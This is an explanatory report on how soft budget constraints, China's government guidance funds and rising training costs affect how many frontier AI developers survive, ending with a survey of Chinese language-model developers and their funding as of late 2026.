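# How state subsidies and soft budget constraints shape the number of frontier AI developers

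## What a soft budget constraint is and how it affects the number of firms

Economists say a firm has a soft budget constraint if it expects an outside body to cover losses that it cannot cover itself, and acts on that expectation. Under a hard budget constraint, a firm that cannot cover its losses has to close, shrink or find a buyer. Companies that train the strongest artificial-intelligence (AI) models often spend more than they earn, some of them for years, and they stay in business only as long as private investors, a parent company, a bank, a city or a national government pays the difference. The distinction matters for AI because training has become so expensive that, without government money, the market might support only a few developers, while governments, above all China's central and local governments, fund many.

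An outsider can't easily tell from a loss alone whether a developer's budget constraint is soft or hard. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, showed revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes that net loss to an accounting change the company had to make when its shares rose in value, which was to revalue notes that were effectively shares already. Cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion, and the company still held $131 billion of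 the $141 billion it had raised. Investors funded Anthropic through its losses because they expected a profit, and they could have stopped at any funding round.

### Subsidy, rescue and patient investment

The Hungarian economist János Kornai first proposed the idea of the soft budget constraint in 1976. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) described it as a weakening of the link between what a firm spends and what it earns, which happens when another institution, typically the state, will pay the excess. Softness is a matter of degree, and a firm's constraint is softer the more likely it thinks help is. That help can take the form of subsidies, tax exemptions or cheap credit. His cases were Hungary, Yugoslavia and China, though he saw milder versions in mixed economies too. In *The soft budget constraint*, Kornai (2014) added that a single bailout does not create the syndrome,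 which develops when firms come to expect rescue. A soft constraint therefore depends on what firms believe before they fail, and a government could in principle soften budgets without rescuing anyone, if enough firms were convinced that it would.

Fixed subsidies, rescues and patient investment are easy to confuse. If a government promises a developer a fixed subsidy of 5 units a year, the developer is richer, but it still has to close if it loses 6 units a year before the subsidy, so its budget constraint is as hard as before. A rescue is money the developer receives because it failed to live within its budget. Patient investment also covers losses, sometimes very large ones, but the investor planned for them and expects a return that will make up for them.

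*Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) defines a budget constraint as soft when a firm can extract more money later than its backer would have thought worth paying at the start. A backer who knew the full bill at the outset would still have agreed to a fixed subsidy or a patient investment, but not to a rescue, even though the rescue may be sensible at the time. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) proposes an interpretation broad enough to cover market economies as well as socialist ones. The concept is hard to apply in practice because outsiders rarely know what a backer would have agreed to. The best evidence comes when a developer misses its targets, because a patient investor then cuts the price it will pay, tightens the terms or leaves.

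### Why a backer pays twice

Ideology and politics explain some rescues, but even a backer who cares only about money will often pay again for a project it regrets funding. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) shows how this happens, and a few numbers can illustrate most of the argument.

Suppose every project costs 10 to start. A good project finishes on time and returns 14. A bad one needs another 10 and then returns 12, for a total loss of 8, so no backer would knowingly choose it. But the founder knows which kind of project she has, and the backer finds out only after spending the first 10, which it can't recover by stopping. If the backer stops, it loses 10. If it spends another 10 and collects 12, it loses only 8, so it keeps funding the project. A founder with a bad project applies because she expects the backer to do this.

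A lone backer can survive such behaviour if enough projects are good. With these numbers, it breaks even when two applicants in three are good, since two gains of 4 offset one loss of 8. Threatening to cut off bad projects would be better still, but the threat is not credible, because everyone can see that carrying it out would hurt the backer.

Dewatripont and Maskin showed that splitting the money among several lenders can make the threat believable. If the original lender has only 10, a newcomer must supply the other 10. The project's final payoff depends on how closely the original lender supervises it, which the newcomer cannot observe. The newcomer will also want a share of the proceeds, so the original lender does all the supervising for only part of the reward. It therefore supervises less, and the expected payoff drops from 12 to, say, 9. Because 9 cannot repay the newcomer's 10,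 the newcomer does not lend and the project stops. The original lender loses 10, whereas a lone lender who funded the whole project would have lost 8. The benefit is that founders with bad projects do not apply in the first place, because they see that nobody will pay the second instalment.

Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, surveyed other ways to achieve this. In a model by Huang and Xu, two financiers have conflicting interests and each holds private information about how best to continue a troubled project. Because they cannot agree on an efficient plan, they may do better to liquidate. Their disagreement is useful because founders can predict it. Maskin and Xu connected this to venture capital, where several investors usually back one risky company.

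This discipline works only under certain conditions, and some of them seem doubtful for AI. One is that founders must lose something if their project is stopped early. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, if founders gain even from a project that ends halfway, good and bad founders alike seek money and get it, however many lenders there are. Someone who has run a failed AI laboratory may well gain this way, since she takes her skills and reputation to her next employer.

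For split financing to impose discipline, the lenders must also care only about money. Suppose a government values a developer's jobs and prestige at 3. It will then put in the second 10 for a payoff of 9, because 9 plus 3 exceeds 10. If a public lender with wider aims takes the newcomer's place, it can therefore undo the discipline. Dewatripont and Maskin and the later survey both suggest that a funder who counts social benefits refinances more readily than a profit-seeking bank.

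Whether a project is refinanced also depends on who decides. Maskin described a model by Li in which refinancing goes ahead if either the lender or the firm's manager wants it, which is how Li represented public ownership. Suppose a project needs a second investment of 10 and would return only 9. A lender deciding alone would refuse and avoid a loss of 1. If the manager can also approve the refinancing and gains 3 from finishing, the lender would have to pay her 3 to agree to stop, so it accepts the loss of 1 instead.

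A hard budget constraint can also keep good projects from being funded. Dewatripont and Maskin added to their model a very profitable project that also needs two instalments, costing 20 and paying, say, 30. Halfway through, outsiders cannot tell it from the bad one. Lenders who never pay a second instalment will fund neither, so capable founders choose quick, modest projects instead. The same economy can then settle into either of two stable outcomes, with small lenders funding short projects or large lenders funding long ones. When good founders are common and the long projects pay enough, the second outcome is better for everybody, even though it also funds bad projects. Training a frontier model resembles the long project. A backer with enough money to wait for a slow success can also keep funding a slow failure, and outsiders cannot tell which it is from the second payment.

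### Research when nobody knows which approach works

Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu extended the argument to research, where even the founder does not know at the start whether the project will overrun. In Maskin and Xu's version, a project has a research stage and then a development stage, and the founder learns during research whether it will overrun, but the investors do not. With the same totals as before, research might cost 2, development 8 and the overrun 10, with an expected payoff of 12. A founder who foresees the overrun and expects no help with it stops after research, so the investors lose 2, but if she expects help she carries on and they lose 8.

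Qian and Xu (1992), in *Innovation and financial constraints centralised and decentralised economies*, called this consequence "too-late-to stop". It follows that the harm from a soft budget constraint comes after entry. Starting many projects can be the right policy. In one hypothetical example, success is worth 100 to society, each independent approach costs 10 and has a one in five chance of success, and a second success adds nothing to the first. A single attempt has a net value of 10. Four attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 59 per cent and have a net value of 19. A fifth would add only about 8 for a cost of 10. Four is therefore the best number of laboratories in this example, although an auditor would see their pursuit of the same goal as waste.

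Soft budgets can crowd an industry, but they may also keep projects from starting. A state that knows it cannot stop bad projects once they begin will try to screen them out beforehand with committees and expert reviews. *Innovation and Bureaucracy under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (Qian and Xu, 1998) argues that such screening rejects promising projects, delays others and may reduce the number of parallel attempts, especially where uncertainty is high and the research stage costs little. The paper uses this argument to explain why centralised economies did badly in computers but not in nuclear power or aerospace, where the science was better known in advance.

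Soft budget constraints therefore reduce exit, but their effect on entry depends on who decides which firms get funding. A single ministry with one budget may fund fewer developers than a market would, while many cities, each backing its own favourite from its own budget, may fund more. AI falls between Qian and Xu's examples because little is known about what will work, as with early computers, but the research stage is expensive.

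### How many firms a market holds

A small example shows how money from outside changes the count. Let customers spend V in total on some product. N equal firms share the market, so each takes V/N in sales. Competition squeezes prices as firms are added, and each firm keeps a margin of 1/N on what it sells. Each therefore earns V/N² before paying a fixed cost F, which it must pay to have a product at all. Firms enter as long as V/N² is at least F, which makes the number of firms the largest whole number that does not exceed the square root of V/F. With V at 100:

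| Fixed cost F | Share the firm pays itself | Firms the market holds | Each earns, before the fixed cost | Each would earn with one more firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 2 | 25.0 | 11.1 |
| 16, with a subsidy for half | 8 | 3 | 11.1 | 6.3 |

Raising the fixed cost fourfold reduces the number of firms from five to two. A subsidy that covers half of each firm's higher fixed cost brings the number back up to three. The government pays 24 in total to keep the third firm in the market, while the three firms together earn only 33 before fixed costs of 48.

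Because that subsidy is fixed and known in advance, the budget constraint is, strictly, still hard. It becomes soft when firms think the state might rescue them. If each firm thinks there is an even chance that the state will end up paying its whole fixed cost, its expected cost is also 8, and a risk-neutral firm enters just as it would with the half subsidy. Three firms enter again, though this time the government has promised and budgeted nothing. In AI, the fixed cost also recurs with every new generation of models. A developer that has paid for its last model can keep selling it while sales cover running costs, so an expected rescue matters most when the next training bill arrives and the developer decides whether to stay or leave.

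Real markets differ from the example in ways that can reverse its result. In the table, every firm gets the subsidy. If only one entrant gets it, three firms again earn 11.1 each, but the two unsubsidized firms each need 16 to stay, so one of them leaves. The market still has two firms, so a country that subsidizes a developer at home can push out one abroad without changing the total.

Developers also partly choose their fixed cost, since they spend more to outdo one another. If two firms respond to a half subsidy by doubling their spending to 32, each still pays 16 of its own money, and the market still holds two firms. The subsidy then leads to bigger training runs but no extra firms. Dividing a market along national borders can also change the number of firms. When F is 4, a single market of 100 holds five firms, while two closed markets of 50 hold three each, or six in total. The example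 leaves out parent companies that pay for AI with other profits, developers that give their models away, and investors who are betting on a future V many times larger than today's.

The number of firms can in turn affect how soft their budgets are. In a model by Segal that Maskin described, a monopolist deliberately passes up an investment that would make it profitable, because the government will pay to keep the only producer going. This strategy fails when there are many firms. If ten firms exist and the government wants two, a firm that holds out for a subsidy has at best a one in eight chance of getting it, so it does better to invest. But this result depends on a single government considering all ten firms. If each firm is in a different city and each city's government considers only its own firm, every firm is in the same position as the monopolist.

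Maskin and Xu cited work by Qian and Xu, who argued that China's local governments hardened budgets because they lacked the funds to bail out loss-makers. They also cited Qian and Roland, who argued that competition among localities for outside capital makes each yuan spent on a rescue more costly. However, while a large number of failing firms is harder to rescue individually, it is also harder to abandon all at once. In a model by Perotti, so many firms get into trouble together that each counts on a collective bailout, and even those that could reform do not.

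Some evidence suggests that the form of state funding affects entry. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* examined a reform of the country's budget law that tightened local finances and led cities to shift from subsidizing companies to buying stakes in them. It associates this shift with fewer but better new firms. The finding concerns Chinese industry broadly, with government investment concentrated in manufacturing, so it is at most a hint about AI. It is consistent with the arithmetic, though, because a general subsidy lowers F for every entrant, while an investor chooses which firms to fund.

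### Rising training costs and a thinner field

For AI developers, F has grown quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI's GPT-2 cost $50,000 to train, GPT-3 $2.1 million and GPT-4 $41 million. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports Epoch figures showing that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 and 3.5 a year since 2020.

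Estimates of the current cost of developing a frontier model differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at hundreds of millions of dollars and projects that the largest runs will pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) starts from about $1.5 billion for a frontier run in 2026 and reaches $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce. The later figures are scenarios, and past forecasts in this field have predicted cost increases too early. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that frontier models trained in 2024 would cost on the order of $1 billion, but the 2026 safety report still places that threshold in the future.

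The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Developers also pay for failed experiments, staff and data, and increasingly for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces huge numbers of trial answers and training rewards the better ones. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running models at record scores on several standard tests had risen 3- to 18-fold a year, and considers it plausible that reinforcement learning costs move with it. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That figure covers much more than any one training run. Mowshowitz put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

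In the example above, costs that grow 3.5 times in a year while customers' spending stays constant would cut the number of firms almost in half. But Almazora reports a twelvefold jump in Anthropic's revenue, which shows that spending (V) can grow very fast, and if it keeps pace with costs (F), the number of firms need not fall at all. Rising training costs reduce the number of firms only when they grow faster than what customers, or investors expecting later customers, will pay. Consolidation, a fall in the number of independent competitors through exits and mergers, is therefore reasonable to expect among developers with small revenues, but much less so among the leaders.

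Meanwhile, the cost of staying slightly behind the frontier has dropped. *Memory Scarcity* estimates that the cost of matching the previous frontier, by further training an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), is falling from tens of millions of dollars towards single-digit millions. *Sovereign by necessity* likewise notes that any fixed level of capability quickly becomes cheap. A company that cannot afford the next frontier run can therefore build on another developer's model, sell services and perhaps make money for the first time.

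### What counts as a frontier developer

Because that retreat is so easy, counting companies would give the wrong number of frontier developers. A frontier developer here is an organisation that trains its own general-purpose base models (the large models produced by initial training on broad data) and whose best model is no more than twelve months behind the strongest in the world. The gap is the time since the leading model first reached the level of the developer's best model.

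The twelve-month window is a judgement. A three-month window would exclude a healthy developer that was between releases. With costs growing 3.5 times a year, a frontier training run two years ago cost about a twelfth of what one costs today, so a two-year window would include firms that spend much less. Common capability tests are also imprecise, so a developer near the threshold could fall on either side.

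Exit means leaving the frontier, whether the developer closes, sells itself to a rival or stops training its own base models. A firm can prosper after exiting, or stay at the frontier while losing billions. State money affects both whether a company survives and whether it stays at the frontier, but not equally. A grant that pays salaries and rent may keep a company alive for years, but if it does not also pay for the next training run, the number of frontier developers still falls.

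## China's government guidance funds

Much of the Chinese state's money for young technology companies passes through guidance funds, which are investment funds that government bodies set up to draw other money into industries the state favours. The central government has some, and provinces, cities and city districts have many more. KrASIA, a business news site, traces their spread to a 2014 revision of the budget law that let higher authorities take back money a local government had left idle for more than two years. Officials put the money into funds to avoid losing it. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that local governments founded an average of 238 funds a year from 2013 to 2018, though the average has since dropped to 115.

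### From a city budget to a company

A city can put money from taxes or land sales into a guidance fund only after the fund is approved. Under guidelines from the General Office of the State Council (2025), the office of China's cabinet, the State Council approves national funds, provinces and cities approve their own, and counties need approval from the government above them. The city's finance department decides how much to pay in and when. It can pay directly or have a state-owned company invest on its behalf.

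The yuan then goes into a parent fund, along with money from outside partners. Official documents call the partners' money "social capital", although the partners are often state-owned companies or state banks. On paper, government departments should not interfere in specific investments, because the General Office has told them not to. Under 福建省财政厅's *福建省省级政府投资基金管理办法* (2025), the rules for Fujian province's own funds, departments generally do not choose projects or take part in investment decisions.

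In practice, officials often keep a say in investment decisions. Beraja and colleagues describe government agencies that run the parent fund and hold a veto. In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Wang reports, based on interviews with investors and start-up employees in China, that some guidance-fund managers want to approve every decision or pick the companies themselves. Liang Sumin, a partner at Inno Investment Bank, told KrASIA that many state investments need approval at a "secretary-level meeting", the secretary being the local Communist Party chief.

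Most of the money passes from the parent fund to sub-funds. A sub-fund's manager, often a private venture-capital firm, looks for companies and negotiates the price, but the city can still influence the manager by promising more money. Xiamen, a city in Fujian, plans to do this in 厦门市人民政府办公厅's *厦门市运用政府投资基金赋能产业链发展的若干措施* (2025). It will choose three to five investment firms as partners in a 5 billion yuan fund for AI and other new industries, rank them partly on how many projects they bring to the city, and use the ranking to decide who gets further money. This gives the firms good reason to prefer companies that will move to Xiamen.

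The company finally receives the yuan in exchange for shares, usually a minority stake. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) found that the state typically influences AI firms through board seats and preferred shares, while private managers, often the founders, run the business. If the company later runs short of cash, no single official decides whether to save it. Even if the sub-fund has nothing left to invest and the parent fund refuses to give it more money, a fund from another city can invest without approval from either.

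Guidance funds extend down to the district level. *包头市白云鄂博矿区产业高质量发展基金管理办法* (白云鄂博矿区人民政府, 2026), published in March, sets the rules for a 50 million yuan (about $7 million) fund in Bayan Obo, a mining district in Inner Mongolia. A fund that size can help a small supplier but could not pay for a frontier training run.

### How much money there is, and how much of it is for AI

Wang puts the total capital of guidance funds at 7.7 trillion yuan, about $1.1 trillion, at the end of 2024. Backers had committed this money but had not necessarily paid it in. The total also includes partnerships with private firms to build infrastructure, which have little to do with technology companies. Narrower counts are smaller, including the estimate of money under management in *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图* (杨, 2025).

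| Amount | What it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7 trillion yuan | Commitments to 2,178 funds, including infrastructure partnerships | End of 2024 | Wang |
| 6.44 trillion yuan | Commitments to the 2,023 funds that remain without those partnerships | End of 2024 | Wang |
| 10.39 trillion yuan | What the same 2,023 funds aim to raise | End of 2024 | Wang |
| About 4.5 trillion yuan | Money under management in more than 2,000 funds | Mid-2024 | 杨 |

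The state has also become the main investor in Chinese private equity as other investors have left. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-linked investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the commitments tracked by the data firm Zerone in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021. Their share rose partly because the total shrank. Wang reports that deals with a foreign investor fell from 54.8 per cent of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018 to about 20 per cent in 2023, and that venture fundraising in 2024 was close to a ten-year low. Soft budget constraints are now harder to detect, because fewer private investors remain whose lower offers or refusals to invest would reveal that a developer is struggling.

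Two national funds invest in AI. In January 2025 the industry and finance ministries set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), part of which came from the state's existing chip fund. According to Wang, it targets early-stage companies anywhere in the AI supply chain, from computing and data to robots and self-driving cars. Less than a year later the finance ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, launched a national venture capital guidance fund of 100 billion yuan. It pays into three regional funds, around Beijing, Shanghai and the southern cities near Hong Kong, and these pay into sub-funds that private firms usually manage. The planners hope it will attract a trillion yuan from regional governments and private investors. The regional funds have signed more than 25 deals, in quantum computing, drugs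 and chips as well as AI.

These sums are large for start-ups but modest for frontier training. The whole AI fund is worth slightly less than Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026, and it has to cover many companies over many years. Chinese developers may need less than Anthropic, but a stake from this fund alone is still more likely to keep a company open than to pay for several generations of frontier models.

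Local governments also help in kind. Some cities issue computing vouchers, credits that cover part of a company's bill for rented processors. Others offer land, as a Beijing development zone did when its investment arm contributed 370,000 square metres to a display factory. A voucher is a fixed subsidy, and becomes a rescue only if the city issues more after the developer has overspent. Vouchers do more to keep a developer at the frontier than help with rent does, although companies that only run or adapt another developer's model can use them too.

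### Which AI companies the funds chose

Beraja and colleagues made the most detailed study of where the money went. The money is hard to trace because guidance funds mostly invest in other funds, which received 73 per cent of the money in the study's data. A province's parent fund might pay into a second fund, which pays into a third, which buys shares in a company. The researchers used China's company register to follow shareholdings through as many as four such layers, stopping whenever they reached a business that makes or sells something. They linked more than 90 per cent of the money to companies this way.

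The paper's data run to mid-2023 and cover 1,863 government funds, 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 companies. The paper describes $912 billion both as the amount the funds invested and as their total capital. The second seems more likely, because the paper also reports that $184 billion went to AI companies and that AI made up 23 per cent of the money invested, which implies total investment of about $800 billion.

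The paper's definition of an AI company is loose. The economists searched companies' registered business descriptions for terms such as "machine learning", but also "big data" and "automation", and found about 1.4 million matches. Government funds had backed 9,623 of these. SCCEI's summary of the study, *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, mistakenly gives 1.4 million as the number that received money. Very few of the 9,623 can have trained large general-purpose models, because the data end only months after ChatGPT set off the race to build them in China.

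Government funds are spread more evenly across China than private ones. Private venture firms cluster in the rich coastal provinces, while poorer provinces have a larger share of the country's government funds than of its AI companies. State money therefore reached founders whom private investors would probably not have met.

Government funds also chose companies with weaker records than private investors did. The economists measured a company's record by the number of AI software products it had made before its first investment. Compared with unfunded companies of the same age and province, government-backed companies had about one more product and privately backed companies about three more. By 2023 these leads had grown to roughly seven and eighteen products. Government-backed companies had still grown faster in percentage terms, outgrowing unfunded companies by about 530 percentage points,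 compared with about 410 for privately backed companies. The difference remains when the economists allow for a company's age and earlier output. However, percentage growth is easier from a low base, and a count of products doesn't measure sales.

Private investors tended to follow government funds. Of the 4,115 AI companies backed by both, 71 per cent got government money first. Private investors seem to have reacted more to the government's choice of a company than to the money itself. A later private investment was 21 percentage points more likely when a fund from the company's own region had bought shares directly than when a fund from elsewhere had invested through intermediaries. The difference was 23 points for companies with little software to show and 14 points for those with more.

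The economists interpret this to mean that officials know something about local companies or coming policy that private investors do not. Private investors may also follow because they expect the state to support a company it has picked. The economists acknowledge that government connections may play some role, but they have no way to measure this expectation. If it is common, one city's stake could soften a company's budget constraint even when most of the company's later funding is private.

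The study offers almost no evidence about rescue. A weak record before the first investment may mean that officials are propping up a poor company or that they have found a good one early, and the later growth fits the second explanation somewhat better. Either way, this evidence concerns the first investment, not a later rescue. A test of rescue would take companies that had missed a target and compare which of them got another round, from whom and at what price. Beraja and colleagues did not do this, and they add that nobody yet knows whether the returns justify the money.

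### Whether officials would pay again

Local officials have reasons to keep a company going that private investors lack. According to KrASIA, state investors calculate the jobs, tax revenue and local output an investment would bring before they commit money. An official whose promotion depends on local growth is in much the same position as the government in the first section that paid again for the sake of jobs and prestige.

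Reinvestment requirements, which oblige a company that takes local state money to bring business or investment to the locality, give local governments more reason to keep a developer in business. Suppose a developer takes 100 million yuan from each of three cities and promises to spend 100 million yuan in each. It now has three offices, perhaps two more than it needs, which raises its costs. Each city also has more to lose if the developer fails, because local officials would have to explain the empty office.

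When many cities want the same industry, a struggling company can also look for a new sponsor. Wang describes how provinces and cities shift their funds towards whatever field Beijing has just named as a priority. Unitree, a maker of humanoid robots, attracted state investors from Shenzhen, Beijing and Shanghai within a few years. Unitree was thriving and didn't need a rescue, but a failing company could also seek investors in several cities. A city that wants its own AI industry might then provide the second round of funding that a new, profit-seeking funder refuses in Dewatripont and Maskin's model.

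The contracts, however, usually require a company to repay its investors if it falls short, which is the opposite of a rescue. According to Wang, more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a redemption clause, under which the company must buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target such as a stock-market listing. If a fund paid 100 million yuan for its shares, and the company missed a five-year listing deadline, then at 8 per cent simple interest the company would owe 140 million yuan just when its prospects had worsened.

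In about two-thirds of cases the founder is liable too. Wang reports that investors have begun to pursue founders' personal assets and to have those who can't pay put on a national blacklist of debtors. Chinese founders therefore often have something to lose when a project stops early, as Dewatripont and Maskin's argument requires. Investors are under pressure to act quickly because guidance from the Supreme People's Court gives them six months to use the right once a missed target triggers it, and because each wants to be paid before the others take the remaining money.

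Wang's figures cover the whole market and do not separate state funds from private ones, which may be less forgiving. Investors with a right to demand repayment may also not use it, and a city that lets the deadline pass softens the budget constraint without spending any money. Another city could even supply the cash that repays the first. But many AI companies do fail. Wang cites a count of roughly 80,000 that dissolved or deregistered within two years, though most were presumably tiny, and the count does not show what would happen to a famous one.

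Officials' short terms could harden or soften the budget constraint. Wang reports that local officials change posts every three to five years and favour investments that look successful by then. An official who arrives after a bad investment can blame a predecessor and refuse more money. One who is about to leave may prefer a small extra payment that postpones the failure until a successor is in charge. Short terms certainly shorten the investment horizon, so that funds with nominal lives of 15 to 20 years end up having to show results in three to five. But officials who want quick profits may also be willing to hide losses, so their impatience is weaker evidence of a hard constraint than the redemption clauses are.

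### Does competition among cities harden budgets?

Qian and Roland argue that competition for outside capital raises the opportunity cost of rescues. Suppose a city has 10 to spend. It can save a failing factory, which is worth 11 to it in jobs and taxes, or build a road worth 10.5, so it saves the factory. If outside investors can choose among cities, and the road would attract a new plant worth another 3, the road is worth 13.5. The city then builds the road and lets the factory close, and factory managers can work this out in advance. The gain to the country as a whole may be smaller, because the plant might only have moved from one city to another.

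The argument depends on the city having only 10. If it can borrow another 10 from a bank it influences, it builds the road and saves the factory. Qian and Roland therefore combined local control of spending with central control of money and credit.

Some of this carries over to guidance funds. A second payment to a failing company uses money that could attract a new one, and many cities are short of cash. The credit condition holds less firmly. In *加速政府投资基金的规范化及市场化运营*, 周 (2025) explains that the central government has tightly restricted new borrowing by the companies local governments use to raise money, and that these companies have turned to guidance funds partly to get money from the budget. The General Office had to forbid cities to use irregular borrowing to pay into the funds or to make state companies and banks pay for them.

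A bigger difference is what the cities compete for. Qian and Roland's failing factory stayed where it was, and the city weighed saving it against attracting capital that could move. A failing AI developer can itself move, because most of its value is in its engineers and models. If one city declines to save it, a rival may do so and gain the office, the jobs and the publicity. KrASIA mentions Hefei's bailout of Nio, the electric-car maker, as one of the few state investments to make headlines. Competition probably hardens budgets for the thousands of ordinary AI companies that no other city wants, but it may well soften them for the handful of developers near the frontier.

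### What the central government allows

Beijing has tried to discipline the funds in three rounds of rules. In the January 2025 guidelines, the General Office told governments not to create funds to lure companies from elsewhere, and encouraged them to reduce or drop reinvestment requirements. It also said that a government should not, in principle, run two funds for the same industry. But several funds may give one project continuous support on market terms, and the guidelines recommend follow-on investment in industries that take a long time to develop. Only the phrase about market terms distinguishes patient follow-on investment from a rescue in the text.

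The planning agency's January 2026 working measures, 国家发展改革委's *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), are stricter on promises made beforehand. Government funds may not guarantee the debts of a company or project, take on unlimited liability, or add to hidden local debt through loans disguised as equity. This rules out formal guarantees, the clearest kind of soft budget constraint, but it cannot prevent an unwritten expectation of help.

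In June 2026 the General Office went further with a document on all private investment funds. The rating-agency analyst 王 (2026), in *从扩规模到提质量*, quotes its main provisions. Counties and districts may not, in principle, set up new government funds, and provinces should merge funds that resemble each other. Whoever starts and approves a fund is responsible for it. Local governments may not misuse private funds to borrow, to pay off debts or to deal with troubled companies. The ban on dealing with troubled companies comes closest to a rule against rescues, but the Chinese wording can be read as covering only dealings that break some other rule. A city that buys new shares in a struggling developer at a negotiated price could say it is simply investing.

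The crackdown on disguised loans could weaken redemption clauses. 徐 and 赵 (2026) cite guidance from judges of the Supreme People's Court that treats a deal as a loan if the investor wants only to collect a fixed return, rather than to own and help run the company. A buy-back right is a common sign of a loan but not proof of one. According to 王, the June document also promises rules on contracts that tie payments to whether a company meets its targets. If those rules make state funds give up their buy-back rights, Chinese founders will have the more patient investors the government wants for them, but they will no longer be subject to buy-backs, the strongest discipline they now face.

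Official policy is now more tolerant of losses. The General Office tells evaluators to accept normal investment risk and not to judge a fund on one project or one year, and it encourages rules that spare managers from blame if they acted diligently and legally. Shanghai already has such rules for its state-owned companies' funds, according to 上海市国资委's *《关于进一步推动市国资委监管企业私募股权投资基金高质量发展的指导意见》政策解读* (2026). This tolerance applies to the fund's manager, and it can make the budget constraint harder for the company the fund invests in. Managers who face an inquiry over every loss have a reason to keep funding a failing company so that the loss never appears in the accounts, and protecting them from blame makes it easier for them to stop.

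The effect on the number of sponsors is less certain. The planning agency's measures require each province to list the industries its funds should favour, and ask overlapping funds to adjust and to wind up when their terms end. Yet the scoring system it issued at the same time gives 60 per cent of the weight to a fund's fit with policy and names generative AI among the target fields, which are the same for every province, according to 环球网's *四部门重磅发文,政府投资基金力挺新质生产力* (2026). Local governments are also still planning new funds. In November 2026, development zones in Hohhot and Liuyang agreed to plan some with a Shanghai venture firm, according to Yicai Global's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups*. Mergers within a province may replace ten small funds with one large one, which is better able to pay for a training run. But two provinces that each want a frontier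 developer can still each support one, because neither has to consider whether the country needs both.

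## China's language-model developers since 2023

Most of the AI companies that guidance funds back have never tried to build a large language model, the kind of general-purpose model behind ChatGPT. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many Chinese companies tried to build one at the same time. Wang reports that China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, roughly 40 per cent of the world's total, and that dozens of the smaller entrants released nearly identical models. Their competition became known as the Hundred Model War.

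### From 130 models to about eight developers

The figure of 130 is a count of models, and one company can release several. Many of the models probably came from companies that were never close to the frontier. Comparing 130 with today's number of frontier developers would therefore greatly exaggerate how many have left.

By early 2025 about eleven Chinese companies were serious contenders. Four were large technology companies: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent. A hedge fund financed DeepSeek. The other six were start-ups that the press called the "six little tigers": Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI.

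Two of the tigers, Baichuan and 01.AI, have since left the frontier. DeepSeek's cheap, capable model became hugely popular in early 2025, and the two companies cut back their work on base models and turned to products for fields such as health care and gaming, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). By June 2026 both had stopped competing in general-purpose models, according to DoNews's *阶跃星辰冲刺港股* (2026).

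Eight of the nine that remain, all but Baidu, appear in Wang's list of Chinese developers now finding customers abroad. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, may have joined the field, since DoNews mentions its MiMo models alongside Zhipu's and Moonshot's as ones that have taken turns attracting attention. A fair count for late 2026 is therefore eight, or ten if the doubtful cases of Baidu and Xiaomi are included.

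All eight probably pass the twelve-month test. *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026) cites an estimate that the best Chinese models are four months behind the leading American ones, down from seven months at the start of the year. So a Chinese developer can trail its best domestic rival by about eight months and still count as a frontier developer. Moonshot clearly passes, because its Kimi K3 model came close to the American leaders. ByteDance is less certain to pass, because it said in August that foreign competitors had pulled ahead of it in language models (Caixin, *T早报｜宇树科技今日开启申购*, 2026).

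| Developer | Main source of money | State money and date | At the frontier in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Its own profits | No sum traced | Yes |
| ByteDance | Its own profits | No sum traced | Yes |
| Tencent | Its own profits | No sum traced | Probably |
| DeepSeek | The hedge fund High-Flyer; since June 2026 also its founder and outside investors | China Mobile, China Telecom and other state-backed investors, October 2026 | Yes |
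| Moonshot | Outside investors, with a $2 billion round in spring 2026 | No sum traced | Yes |
| Zhipu | Outside investors; public shareholders since January 2026 | Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu, Beijing and Shanghai, March to July 2025 | Yes |
| MiniMax | Outside investors; public shareholders since January 2026 | No sum traced | Probably |
| StepFun | Tencent, electronics manufacturers and others | Hong Kong Investment Corporation, May 2026 | Probably |
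| Baichuan | Outside investors | No sum traced | No |
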